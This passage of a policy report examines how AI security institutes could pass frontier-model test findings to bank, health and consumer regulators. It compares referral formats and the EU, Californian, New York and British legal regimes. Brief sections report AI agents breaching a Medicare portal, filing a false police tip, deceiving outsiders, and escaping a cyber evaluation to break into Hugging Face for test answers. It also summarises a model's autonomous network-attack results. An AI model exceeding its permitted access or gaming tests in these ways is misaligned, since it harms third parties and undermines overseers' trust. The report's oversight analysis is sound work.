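A referral should go to a named official and a deputy, because a general mailbox may have no one responsible for it. The official needs enough technical knowledge to understand the finding and enough authority to start a response. If neither the official nor the deputy has acknowledged the referral within one working day, AISI should telephone. Regulators also need up-to-date contacts at AISI and CAISI, because governments reorganise such bodies.

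AISI's published results for Mythos Preview show what a referral to the PRA could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Result | Completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and 22 steps on average |
| Comparison | The next best model averaged 16 steps; a human expert would need about 20 hours for all 32 |
| Conditions | The testers told it to attack and gave it network access and 100 million tokens; nobody defended the network |
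| Uncertainty | It may fail against a well-defended system, but was still improving when the tokens ran out |
| Developer's response | Limited access to selected organisations |
| Urgency | Serious |
| Duty affected | Banks must keep important services going through severe but plausible disruption |
| Question for banks | How quickly can you fix a serious flaw in a system that faces the internet? |
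| Next update | In one month, or sooner if AISI tests a newer version |

The reader should record what the regulator did and why, even if it did nothing. If AISI read in this record that banks had already closed the weakness, it would know it need not send similar findings. The PRA would usually have to report back in general terms, because the law protects what individual banks tell it.

The flow of information back to AISI seems poorly developed. In March 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, received a parliamentary question about how AISI systematically learns of incidents involving certain AI systems in critical national infrastructure. In the answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan described AISI's work with developers and the insights it shares with departments, but did not mention any way for regulators or infrastructure operators to report incidents to AISI. Without such reports,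 AISI cannot easily check whether its tests predict what happens outside the laboratory.

### Handling labels

Security specialists often mark a document with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely the recipient may share it. A British government body devised the protocol in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it.

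| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use for an AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The technical annex |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A finding about an unreleased model |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | A warning that a security company may pass to its customers |
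| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Advice for security staff at all banks |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Published guidance |

A regulator could easily misread TLP:AMBER, because the protocol defines "clients" as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. That definition does not clearly cover the banks that the PRA supervises. If AISI wants the PRA to warn banks, it should say so in the referral.

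The labels also have no legal force of their own. FIRST states that they are not meant to affect freedom of information laws, so a regulator cannot refuse a public request just because a document is marked red. A label does not replace an official classification such as "secret", which restricts who may read a document and how they must store it.

### Five ways to pass on a finding

A written referral is only one way to inform a regulator.

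| Form | Main advantage | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written referral | Leaves a clear record and reaches few people | The reader may misunderstand it | No public example from AISI |
| Convened group | Many firms and authorities can ask questions at once | More people could leak the information | The British finance sector's meeting on Mythos |
| Seconded or cleared staff | The regulator's own specialist sees the evidence | The specialist may not be free to tell colleagues | CAISI's use of evaluators from across government |
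| Published summary | Reaches every regulator at the same time | Leaves out whatever must stay secret | AISI's Mythos evaluation |
| Repeat test by the regulator | Shows whether a real product has the weakness | Needs skilled staff and the right version of the model | Possible in the FCA's testing schemes |

The written referral should be the default because it lets a later inquiry see who knew what and when. A convened group suits a general threat that many firms must prepare for, but it is a poor place to discuss one developer's unfixed fault.

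Secondments take longer to arrange but help with all later findings. A PRA specialist who spent six months at AISI would learn how much a score depends on the test conditions. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that the two countries would explore staff exchanges and would use Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports. It does not mention sector regulators, but such exchanges would suit them too.

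Repeating a test on a product is the best way to learn whether a weakness found in a model also affects that product. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws examples of good and poor practice from AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, two schemes in which firms try out their own AI systems with the regulator's help. If AISI found that a model gave in to pressure from customers, the FCA could ask a bank in one of these schemes to test its chatbot for the same weakness. The FCA would then have its own evidence about the bank, and AISI would not have to hand over its test record. The FCA might not be able to do this if it were banned from using anything derived from the original finding.

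### Mythos and the British banks

The response to Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of financial regulators acting on a test of a frontier model. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. AISI published its results six days after the announcement.

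| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 13 April | AISI publishes its evaluation |
| First half of May | The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) convenes firms, authorities, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI |
| 13 May | AISI publishes results for a newer version |
| 14 May | CMORG holds a webinar for financial firms |
| 15 May | The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issue a joint statement |
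| 4 June | CMORG publishes guidance |
| 9 July | The Governor of the Bank of England writes to Parliament's Treasury Committee |
| 19 November | The financial regulators publish supervisory practices on AI and cyber risk |

CMORG brings financial firms and public authorities together to prepare for disruption. The Bank of England chairs it jointly with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. In May it could build on general guidance on AI risk that its AI taskforce had published a year earlier, as announced in FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025).

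In their joint statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, to fix more flaws and fix them faster, and to check their suppliers and open-source software. CMORG warned that firms might have to fix flaws in days, or sometimes hours, instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

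None of this created a new rule. The joint statement said it introduced no new expectations, and the November practices are not binding. The finding affected banks through the operational resilience rules they already had to follow. Andrew Bailey (2026), the Governor, wrote to the Treasury Committee that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario.

The joint statement came 32 days after AISI's evaluation, which is quick for three authorities writing together. The supervisory practices took 220 days. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would nearly triple in that time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Regulators can act faster by sending a short warning first and detailed advice later, as they did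 here.

Banks paid attention. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026) also reports that 64% said patching and managing flaws had gained the most attention from management. These answers do not show that banks now fix flaws faster. Firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years. That could mean more attacks, better detection or more willingness to report.

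The Bank will also include frontier AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Mythos probably affected the plan but did not start it. The Bank had told the Treasury Committee on 1 April, six days before Anthropic's announcement, that it was adding AI scenarios to its tests.

### Public evaluations and private contact

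Most of what the regulators said about Mythos could have come from public sources. Bailey's letter cites AISI's published evaluation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May. CMORG's guidance brought together existing commentary from industry and public authorities, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026).

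In their joint statement, the authorities went further than AISI's evaluation by saying that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve. AISI had written that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The authorities may have known something that AISI had not published, or they may have left out the caveat. Bailey included the caveat in July and added that other evidence suggested the best models still struggled to work reliably and covertly in realistic conditions.

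Bailey also wrote that the Bank had talked privately to AI companies, AISI and the NCSC, received threat intelligence from the NCSC, and questioned individual banks about their readiness. The Bank could not publish the banks' answers, so Bailey gave Parliament only an overall assessment. AISI attended the CMORG meeting in May, and Bailey wrote that the Bank could draw on AISI's expertise. But his letter does not mention any unpublished finding that AISI passed to the Bank, and he credited the NCSC, not AISI, with helping to develop CMORG's guidance.

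AISI is also not listed as a participant in a newer group. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes a forum, launched in July, where the most important banks and market infrastructures share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC take part. The forum could give AISI much of the feedback it lacks, so AISI should ask to join.

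The case therefore shows that regulators can act quickly on a published evaluation when they already have a group that can meet. It is much weaker evidence that a confidential finding would reach them. Anthropic had already announced the danger, so AISI had little to keep secret, and the restrictions on access gave banks time to prepare. A harder test would be a weakness in an unreleased model whose developer wanted to keep it quiet.

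### The Canadian email

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed a warning to the heads of technology, information security and risk at banks and insurers on 29 April, 16 days before the British authorities issued their joint statement. The email named Claude Mythos as an example of models that greatly shorten the time available to deal with a flaw, and it set out practices for responding faster. The British statement did not name any model.

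Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request and reported on it in July. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that the government had blacked out parts of the email, so some of OSFI's advice remains hidden. The public could still read the model's name and the reason for the warning.

The email is a good model for a first warning because it was short and went to people who could act on it. Its release did little visible harm, since Anthropic and AISI had already published the main facts. If the email had named an unreleased model, the same request might have revealed a commercial secret, or at least forced the government to argue about one. Officials should therefore write each warning assuming that a journalist will eventually read it, and leave out the product's name unless banks need it.

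### Health, consumer and data regulators

The known arrangements for health, consumer and data regulators are less developed than those for British finance, although there may be unannounced contacts.

In health, the MHRA's AI Airlock lets makers of AI medical devices test them with the regulator's help. The MHRA could use it to check whether a weakness that AISI found in a model also affects a device. But the scheme deals with individual products and does not bring hospitals, device makers and AISI together to hear about a new threat. In October, the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to explore how to better protect essential services, including hospitals, against AI risks.

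Consumer regulators have good systems for sharing complaints. American enforcement agencies, for example, can search reports of fraud in the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database. These systems could help CAISI learn how people misuse models, but people normally complain only after someone has been harmed.

A more useful precedent is the memorandum the ICO signed with the NCSC in September 2023. Under it, the NCSC shares general information about cyber threats but does not tell the ICO about a particular organisation's incident without that organisation's consent. AISI could start sharing general information with regulators in the same way immediately. The argument for requiring consent is weaker for AISI, because it would protect the maker of a faulty product rather than the victim of an attack.

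The members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum could prepare by agreeing on one referral form and one list of contacts. But the forum would be a poor place to send findings. The Bank of England and the MHRA are not members, and a finding meant for one regulator would reach three others, including some that can fine the developer.

In the United States, the TRAINS Taskforce deals with national security. Its founding members in 2024 included the National Institutes of Health, which belongs to the same department as the FDA but does medical research and does not regulate devices. For a finding to reach the FDA through the taskforce, someone would have to recognise that it mattered to the FDA and get permission to pass it on.

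*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three American bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. The questions covered Chinese technology, agents used in cyber defence, and control over autonomous systems. The banks' answers will not include CAISI's findings on unreleased models.

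Health regulators could start with a small version of CMORG, in which the MHRA, the health service, a few device makers and AISI meet twice a year. They could also hold a rehearsal in which AISI sends an invented finding about a medication assistant on a Friday afternoon, and the members check whether the right person at the MHRA has read it by Sunday. The Bank of England is preparing a much larger exercise, on how financial authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once.

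### Two notifications that came too late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

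In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In October, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions on real websites, including this one, that took place during evaluations or internal use. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

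The small effects do not excuse the delays. For at least two months, the Australian government could not check whether anyone else had entered the portal the same way, or decide whether to warn patients. If someone had believed the Philadelphia tip, detectives could have pursued an innocent person.

A notification deadline would solve only part of this problem, because it starts when someone has credible evidence. A two-day limit would have brought the news forward by about two months or more if OpenAI knew about the breach in June, but if it noticed only in September, it needed better monitoring. The police complaint about Anthropic covers both detection and reporting, so a deadline might have saved anything from a few days to most of the two months. Companies should record when an incident happened, when they noticed it and when they told someone, so that a regulator can see whether detection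 or reporting was slow.

AISI could not have passed on either incident unless the developer had told it. A testing agreement could therefore require the developer to report incidents in its own tests to AISI within the same two days. The affected organisation should hear first, since it can close the portal or discard the tip, and its regulator should hear next. AISI came close to this standard after its own incident in July, when it briefed the NCSC on the day of discovery.

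## Putting the channel into law

A testing agreement can require a developer to report its own incidents within two days, but only if the developer signs it. A statute could bind every developer, including those that have never given AISI or CAISI access to a model. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and committees in Parliament and members of Congress want further legislation. The table compares five current arrangements by what each would do for a sector regulator.

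| Arrangement | Who can compel testing or information? | Who receives it? | May sector regulators get it? | How is it protected? | What if the developer refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can compel both | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, if they are investigating a high-risk AI system | Duty of confidentiality in Article 78 | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
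| California's SB 53 | The state can compel reports, but not tests | The Office of Emergency Services | Yes, if that office or the attorney general chooses | Exemption from the state's public records law | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state can compel reports, but not tests | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The department is itself a financial regulator | Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish | A penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
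| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody | Federal reviewers | Unknown, because the terms are secret | Terms that the White House has not published | Nothing |
| British voluntary testing | Nobody | AISI | Only as far as the testing agreement allows | Contract and the general law of confidence | Nothing |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, power over general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that a developer must keep, and any further information it needs to check that the developer is obeying the Act. For the most capable models, the required documents include evaluation results.

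Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can use the model's ordinary programming interface or ask for deeper access, including to source code. The office may do this if the documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a Europe-wide risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult a board of national representatives.

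The Commission can fine a developer that refuses either kind of request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how developers respond to them.

Article 75 contains the gateway to national authorities. Suppose a national medical device authority is investigating a diagnostic assistant built on an American model. It would proceed as follows:

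1. It asks the maker of the assistant for the facts. The maker says truthfully that it does not have them.
2. It tries other reasonable ways of getting them, such as asking the model's developer.
3. If these fail and it cannot finish its investigation, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
4. The AI Office obtains the information, by compulsion if necessary, and passes on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

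Article 78 requires the authority to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Authorities may ask only for what they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article still allows them to exchange information and issue warnings, so confidentiality should not stop the device authority from alerting its counterparts to a danger.

This is the clearest existing example of a legal route from a frontier developer to a sector regulator, but it applies only when an authority is investigating a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes many medical devices and software that scores people's credit. A bank supervisor could use it to examine a lender's scoring tool, but not to find out whether a new model can break into banks, because a criminal's attack is not a high-risk system that the bank has put into service.

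The authority also has to know enough to begin an investigation and explain what information it lacks, while the AI Office decides what is relevant. The FDIC had a similar problem with Washington Mutual when it had to show a risk before it could see the evidence. Because the AI Office doesn't supervise the device maker, it has less reason to guard its files than the OTS had. But an authority that has never seen a test record may still ask for the wrong part of it.

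Article 75 is also little help before release, because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The AI Office would therefore struggle to demand access to an unreleased model, whereas AISI's voluntary agreements can provide that access.

The timetable also limits the gateway, because until the Act's high-risk rules apply to a product, there is no breach of them to investigate. The Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would delay those rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It would also extend the AI Office's own supervision under Article 75. An authority should therefore check the current consolidated text of the Act before it drafts a request.

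British officials have two reasons to watch this system. First, once AISI tells a developer about a weakness, the Commission could probably demand that finding from the developer under Article 91 if it bore on compliance, so a European authority might obtain an AISI finding that the MHRA had never seen. Second, Article 78 lets the Commission and EU governments share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The MHRA could sign one, but AISI might not qualify because it isn't a regulator.

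### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

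The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies" and the federal government, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. California's privacy regulator and the FTC could therefore receive them. This gateway is broader than Article 75 because the recipient doesn't need an open investigation. However, the emergency office has to recognise that an incident matters to a privacy or consumer regulator.

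Most test findings would never enter the reporting system. An incident generally counts only if somebody has died or been injured, if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if a model has deceived its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A laboratory finding that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine would not be reportable, nor would a finding that an unreleased model can break into payment systems.

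The AI agents' actions in AISI's July tests would probably not have been reportable either, because the agents deceived outsiders, not the developers. OpenAI's incident of the same month is harder to classify. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report the incident under California law would depend on whether the models had deceived the company and materially increased a catastrophic risk.

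New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive these reports, assess the developers and publish an annual report.

The department that receives incident reports also supervises banks and insurers that operate in New York. A report about a cyber-attack will therefore go to the same department as the bank examiners, which can use its existing powers to press firms to respond. The arrangement helps health and consumer regulators less. It may also make developers more cautious about what they write, although the department's powers over banks don't let it punish a developer for selling a bank a weak model.

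Neither state's penalty is large enough to deter a leading developer by itself. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. It would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit by the attorney general.

### Federal measures in the United States

The federal government has moved away from mandatory reporting. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Biden's order shows that a president may be able to demand findings without a new law from Congress, though no court ruled on whether his use of the Act was valid.

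Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that this may be well before public release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days, and that the White House postponed a signing ceremony over worries about American competitiveness.

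The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the EU's powers, which rest on published law, with the American review, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers. An FDA official can read the EU's Article 75 and work out what to ask for, but nobody outside the American scheme can do the same with it because the White House has withheld its terms.

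Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. Congress has considered several versions of such oversight. In June, representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require twice-yearly audits of leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

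If the law sent the reports from such audits only to CAISI or the Commerce Department, sector regulators such as the OCC and the FTC would be no better off than now. They might be worse off if the three-year freeze also suspended the reports that California and New York require. That seems likely, because both state laws regulate how companies develop models.

Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One measure would require incident reports and outside audits. Another proposal, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026) in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework that includes federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen.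 Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. This gives sector regulators a chance to ask for a clause naming them as recipients of test findings before the next drafts are settled. They will have to persuade a White House that still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

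### What British committees have proposed

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Three of the ten gaps it identified would affect the supply of findings: access to models, evidence of safety before release, and incident reporting.

Filling those gaps would give AISI more information to share but would not create a route for sharing it with regulators. With an access power, AISI could test every leading model in detail, and the results could still stay inside the Cabinet Office. A requirement for developers to prepare evidence before release would help the MHRA only if the law let it read the parts that concerned health. An incident reporting law would need to specify who receives the reports as well as when they are due.

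The committee does ask the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws will work together, and that strategy is the natural place for a gateway. The committee also says AISI's voluntary cooperation with developers should be protected and strengthened, and stresses that AISI is not a regulator. Any new compulsory power would therefore be better held by another body, which could order a developer to provide a model and ask AISI to test it.

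The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator in July. According to MLex, it could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when someone identified harm. These powers would directly address AISI's inability to act on what it finds. The power over release is also much stronger than anything in the Californian or New York laws.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the work, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their models. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and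 enforce the rules. The committee covered subjects such as discrimination and privacy, which AISI mostly does not test, so a new regulator would also need new kinds of test.

In a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator and said that existing regulators should apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. His approach needs a gateway more than any of the others, because it depends on regulators that have no tests of their own.

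### The government's position

In January 2025 the British government agreed that it needed AI-specific legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Twenty months later it still had not committed to a bill. Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

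Narayan defended voluntary testing to MPs in July but did not rule out legislation, eWeek reported. The minister pointed out that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access.

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government has opposed the most drastic proposal, Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was exploring narrower national security measures. A law written only for national security could repeat the present problem, because it would probably name the intelligence agencies and the NCSC as recipients and leave out the MHRA and the CMA.

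Two other bills might carry a gateway if their scope allowed it. One is a regulation for growth bill, which ministers told the Lords in July they were bringing forward. The other, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would make more companies report cyber incidents, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. As introduced, it did not provide for AISI to receive any of this data. A short amendment could let the bill's regulators share reports with AISI when an AI model seemed to have caused or worsened an incident.

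Select committees normally expect a reply within two months, so the government's response to *Guardrails for growth* is due around 18 January 2027. Before then, regulators that want findings should tell the Cabinet Office which findings they need and what power they lack.

### Arguments for compulsion

Voluntary testing puts the developers that take part at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI test their models in July 2026, and a report about unsanctioned attacks then named those models. A competitor that had kept its models away would have avoided that risk. If the law required every developer above a certain size to take the same tests, none could gain by staying out, and a regulator could compare the results.

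Legal compulsion also removes the tested company's control over access. A developer can now choose which version AISI sees, how long AISI has to test it, and which safeguards to turn off. A bank can't choose which loan files its supervisor may read. The OTS's decision to withhold the home loan files from the FDIC shows how much can depend on a single choice about access.

Developers' incentive to volunteer for testing may also weaken as models become more dangerous. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a blog post by oliritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, argues that developers currently get a useful free service from AISI. But once AISI has told a company about a new risk, people harmed by it may find it easier to sue the company for negligence. The companies with the worst problems would then have the most reason to avoid testing. This is plausible,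 although a company that avoids testing also risks a court asking why.

The same post gives a practical reason to regulate developers as well as the firms that use their models. A government that wants models to resist jailbreaks can ask a few developers once, or it can ask thousands of businesses that lack both the expertise and the access to fix anything. Similarly, if a finding goes to the MHRA or the FCA, the regulator may send hundreds of questions to device makers or banks about a weakness that only the developer can repair.

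### Arguments against compulsion

A developer that is legally compelled to cooperate can choose to do no more than the law requires. It can hand over the model on the last permitted day, with the minimum of documents and no engineer to explain them. AISI's best work has depended on developers giving it unpublished tools and details of their safeguards. These are hard to define in a statute because legislators don't know they exist.

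In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone designed a voluntary scheme. Developers would have reported test results and computing power to a central government office, ideally at least a month before training a model and a month before releasing it. The office would have passed policy advice to regulators, though not necessarily the reports themselves. Mulani and Whittlestone warned that compulsory or duplicated requests might lead companies to share less information, and of lower quality. They also worried that companies might run fewer tests if the results could be used against them, and suggested giving assurances about how the results would be used and perhaps protection from liability.

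RUSI's article offers some support from Europe, stating that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. But the article appeared before the Commission could enforce its powers, and companies may behave differently when refusal can cost them hundreds of millions of euros.

The simple model of a developer's choice helps to show what compulsion can buy. In the earlier example, testing was worth £2 million to the developer, while sharing an unredacted finding with three recipients cost it £3.75 million, so it refused. Now suppose that refusing also has an expected cost, R. The developer will submit if

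V + R > C

where V is the value of testing and C is the expected cost of sharing. Here R must exceed £1.75 million. A £20 million fine with a 10% chance of being imposed would be enough, because its expected cost is £2 million.

The fine changes whether the developer takes part, but it doesn't change V or C, so the developer still sees the test as a £1.75 million loss and has an incentive to keep it short. Redacting the finding cuts C to £1.35 million, which makes the test worthwhile for the developer even without a fine. The safeguards that protect voluntary cooperation are therefore still useful after testing becomes compulsory, because they affect how much help the testers get.

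### Developers outside the jurisdiction

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as the business committee acknowledged. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain and fine companies that don't comply. This would work best on developers with British staff, offices and customers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a badly drafted law could place the heaviest burden on the company that has invested most in the country.

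A developer could also sell its new model in other countries before Britain. British banks would then face attackers who had the model while British testers were still waiting for it. American companies could face conflicting demands if Washington again asked them to keep new models from AISI and Britain ordered them to hand the models over. They would probably obey the government that can shut down their main products.

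Researchers at the University of Surrey advise governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would help AISI more than a British fine if the obstacle were American policy, but less if a developer didn't want the test. The agreement should also say that Britain may share findings with its own sector regulators, or American officials may later object that they agreed only to national security use.

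Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need separate treatment. Parliament can do little to a foreign laboratory that posts one online and has no business in Britain. But AISI can download and test the model without asking the developer, so it doesn't have to promise to keep the results secret. It could send findings about these models to the MHRA or the PRA today. The main limits would be that sharing findings could spread an attack method and that nobody can withdraw the model once people have copied it.

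### Three designs compared

Parliament could add a gateway to voluntary testing, combine the gateway with compulsory testing, or create a single AI regulator that refers cases to the other regulators. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| | Gateway with voluntary testing | Gateway with compulsory testing | Single AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can compel testing? | Nobody | A regulator or minister, with AISI doing the tests | The AI regulator |
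| Who receives the results first? | AISI | AISI | The AI regulator |
| May they go to sector regulators? | Yes, to those on a list | Yes, to those on a list | Only if the law also includes a gateway |
| How are they protected? | A criminal ban on unauthorised disclosure | The same ban, with limits on using compelled answers | The same as for compulsory testing |
| What if a developer refuses? | There is no finding to send | A fine, or a ban on British sales | A fine, conditions on release, or a ban |
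| Time to set up | About a year | Two years or more | Three years or more |

The gateway alone is the quickest design because it needs no new organisation. It would let AISI tell the PRA about a dangerous cyber capability even if the developer's contract forbade it. The developer could respond by refusing the next test, so this design depends most on redaction and limits on enforcement. Developers that dislike the gateway may also ask AISI to start testing without details they would once have volunteered.

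If testing is compulsory, a regulator separate from AISI should issue the orders. Suppose a developer refuses access to a model due for release in 30 days. The regulator would serve a notice, but the developer might challenge it in court, and AISI might not receive the model until after release. The law would need a short timetable and a power to bar British sales until the test began. Otherwise a company could launch on time and pay the fine.

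Compulsion also raises the question of whether prosecutors can use what a developer is forced to disclose. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996) that prosecutors could not rely on answers a businessman had been forced to give. British statutes now commonly restrict the use of such answers, and section 174 of the Financial Services and Markets Act does so for financial investigations. The ruling distinguished answers from material that exists independently of the person's will, such as a blood sample. A model's test results look more like the sample, so a developer would probably need an express term in the new law to keep the results out of court.

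Unlike the other two designs, a single regulator could act on a finding about the model itself. If a model claimed to be human regardless of its operator's instructions, the regulator could make the developer fix it before release, and the CMA would not have to pursue every shop that used it. ControlAI, a campaign group, would turn AISI into this regulator. The Tony Blair Institute would make AISI a technical body at arm's length from ministers, with no regulatory role. Turning AISI into the regulator would save the time needed to recruit testers, but developers might trust it less.

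A new AI regulator would still need a channel to existing regulators. It could delay a model, but unless Parliament also gave it the powers to recall a medical device or tell banks to repair their software, it would have to pass the finding to the MHRA or the PRA. The EU has a central AI Office and still needed Article 75. A new regulator could also wait years for its powers. In April 2021 the CMA set up a unit to regulate the largest digital companies, but the unit's statutory powers did not begin until January 2025.

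If testing found that a released model gives dangerous advice about medicine doses, a legal gateway would let AISI tell the MHRA within days, and the MHRA could act on any regulated device that used the model. Compulsory testing would add little, since anyone can already use the model. A single regulator could also make the developer correct the model for people who use an ordinary chatbot, whom the MHRA cannot protect. For a cyber capability in an unreleased model, access matters most, and compulsory testing would add a great deal if the developer is within the law's reach.

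Parliament should pass the gateway first, because all three designs need it and it would produce evidence, which nobody has now, on whether developers withdraw when findings go to regulators. If important developers refuse access for their own reasons, Parliament should add compulsory testing. If they refuse because of the American government, an agreement with Washington is more likely to work. The case for a single regulator rests mainly on the power to control release, and Parliament can consider that power without making sector regulators wait for its decision.

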